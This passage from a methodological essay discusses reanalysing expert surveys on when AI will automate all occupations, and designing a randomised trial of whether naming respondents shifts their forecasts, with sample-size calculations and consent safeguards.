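(The published date for all occupations was 2116, slightly later than the 2110 in Adamczewski's table.)

The new headline forecast, 2073, is 26 years later than the previous one, 2047, although nobody changed an answer. The fitted curves account for very little of the difference. A gamma curve has only two adjustable parameters, so it often can't pass through all three of a person's answers. For example, one respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Adamczewski judges that more than 15% of the fits were extremely poor, but replacing them hardly changed the combined forecast.

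He is moderately confident that merging the two questions is an improvement, because readers otherwise choose the result they like. He checked 20 articles that cited the survey and found seven that reported at least one of the two results. Six gave only the date for all tasks, and one gave both dates. However, respondents may have understood the two questions differently, in which case the merged date answers neither. The merged date also depends on the choice of equal weighting.

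Adamczewski has very little confidence that the median is better than the average. The median can change abruptly when opinion is polarised, as it was on the question about all occupations. Many answers to that question implied a probability near zero for 2100, and many others implied near certainty. If the sceptics' share fell from 51% to 49%, the median could jump from near zero to near 100%, while the average would rise by only about two percentage points.

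An organiser should choose a main method of analysis before seeing the data, and publish the results of the other methods too. Showing how far experts disagree also helps, because a single date hides the spread. In the reanalysis, the middle half of respondents gave probabilities from 1% to 60% that the milestone would be reached by 2048.

### A trial of naming

The randomised trial proposed earlier would compare a named group of experts with a confidential one. Nobody in either group should see anyone else's answer before giving their own. The number of experts needed depends on how widely their forecasts vary.

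It makes sense to compare the groups by ratio, because moving from 5 years to 10 is a bigger change of opinion than moving from 55 to 60. The analyst would therefore take the logarithm of each person's number of years. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, using the usual 5% threshold for significance, each group needs about

15.7 × σ² / (ln *r*)²

people, where σ is the standard deviation of the logarithms and *r* is the ratio between the two groups' forecasts. If σ is 1, a 20% lengthening of forecasts (*r* = 1.2) takes about 470 people per group. A halving takes only 33.

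The ESPAI data provide a check on this spread. Adamczewski reports that in 2023, the 15th, 50th and 85th percentiles of the answers for the number of years until a 50% chance of HLMI were 7, 20 and 50. If the natural logarithms of the answers are normally distributed, their standard deviation is about 0.95. For all occupations, the percentiles were 20, 70 and 200 years, which gives a standard deviation of about 1.11.

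| Standard deviation of log years | People per group to detect forecasts 20% longer | People per group to detect a halving |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 (assumed) | 470 | 33 |
| 0.95 (HLMI, 2023) | 425 | 30 |
| 1.11 (all occupations, 2023) | 580 | 41 |

The assumption is therefore reasonable. A few respondents gave far longer times than a normal distribution of logarithms would predict, so the organiser should use a rank-based test to limit the influence of these extreme answers.

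A 20% lengthening would add four years to a typical forecast of 20 years. Detecting smaller effects would take a much larger trial. In the theoretical example, concern for reputation moved the average forecast from 16 years to 18, and detecting an effect of that size would take about 1,130 people per group.

A survey as large as ESPAI could recruit two groups of 470. If 10% of invited researchers respond and, as in the psychiatry journal's trial, 76% of those agree to take part, the organiser would need to invite about 12,400 researchers. Researchers may be less willing than reviewers to have their answers published, so the organiser might need to invite more.

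The organiser can reduce the number of respondents needed by first asking everyone, in confidence, about a related milestone, such as the automation of their own job. If those answers correlate at 0.7 with the main forecast, adjusting for them reduces the number needed from 470 to about 240 per group. Using a different milestone makes it harder for people to repeat their first answer.

Naming respondents could also make academics give later dates and company staff earlier ones, leaving the average unchanged. Detecting a difference between the effects on two equally large types of expert would take about four times as many people as detecting an overall effect of the same size. But with 470 people per group, the organiser could probably still detect a change of about 13% in the spread of the forecasts, which would reveal some herding or exaggeration that doesn't change the average.

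#### Dealing with refusals

Participants should agree to accept either condition, named or anonymous, before the organiser assigns them to one, because even a few dropouts from the named group could skew the comparison. If the 10% of the named group with the latest dates dropped out, that group's typical forecast would appear 18% shorter even if naming had changed nobody's answer.

Some people may still leave after learning that they will be named. The organiser should report how many left each group and calculate how far their absence could have changed the result. Answers to the earlier confidential question show whether those who left had expected faster or slower progress.

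Researchers who refuse to be named can still answer the survey confidentially. They would not be part of the trial, but the organiser could compare their forecasts with those of the trial's confidential group. A large difference would suggest that the people willing to be named hold unusual views, and that the trial's result may not apply to other researchers.

#### Publishing names fairly

The organiser needs an expert's permission to publish her name, and she should understand the consequences before giving it. A forecast published online may stay there long after she has changed her mind. The consent form should say where the forecast will appear and who is likely to read it, and advise company staff to check whether their employer allows named forecasts. Managers and supervisors should not recruit their own staff or students, who may feel unable to refuse.

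Telling experts that they will be named and then withholding their names would deceive them, even though it would spare them any embarrassment. Once the deception became known, experts would have less reason to believe the next survey's promise of confidentiality.

A better safeguard is a short period before publication in which anyone in the named group can withdraw their name. If the expert agrees, the organiser can still use the forecast in the group comparison, so a withdrawal does not remove early or late dates from the results. People who know they can withdraw may take the prospect of being named less seriously, which would make the trial understate the effect of naming. The organiser should accept this drawback, because publishing a named forecast that a junior researcher regrets can do more harm than slightly underestimating the effect.
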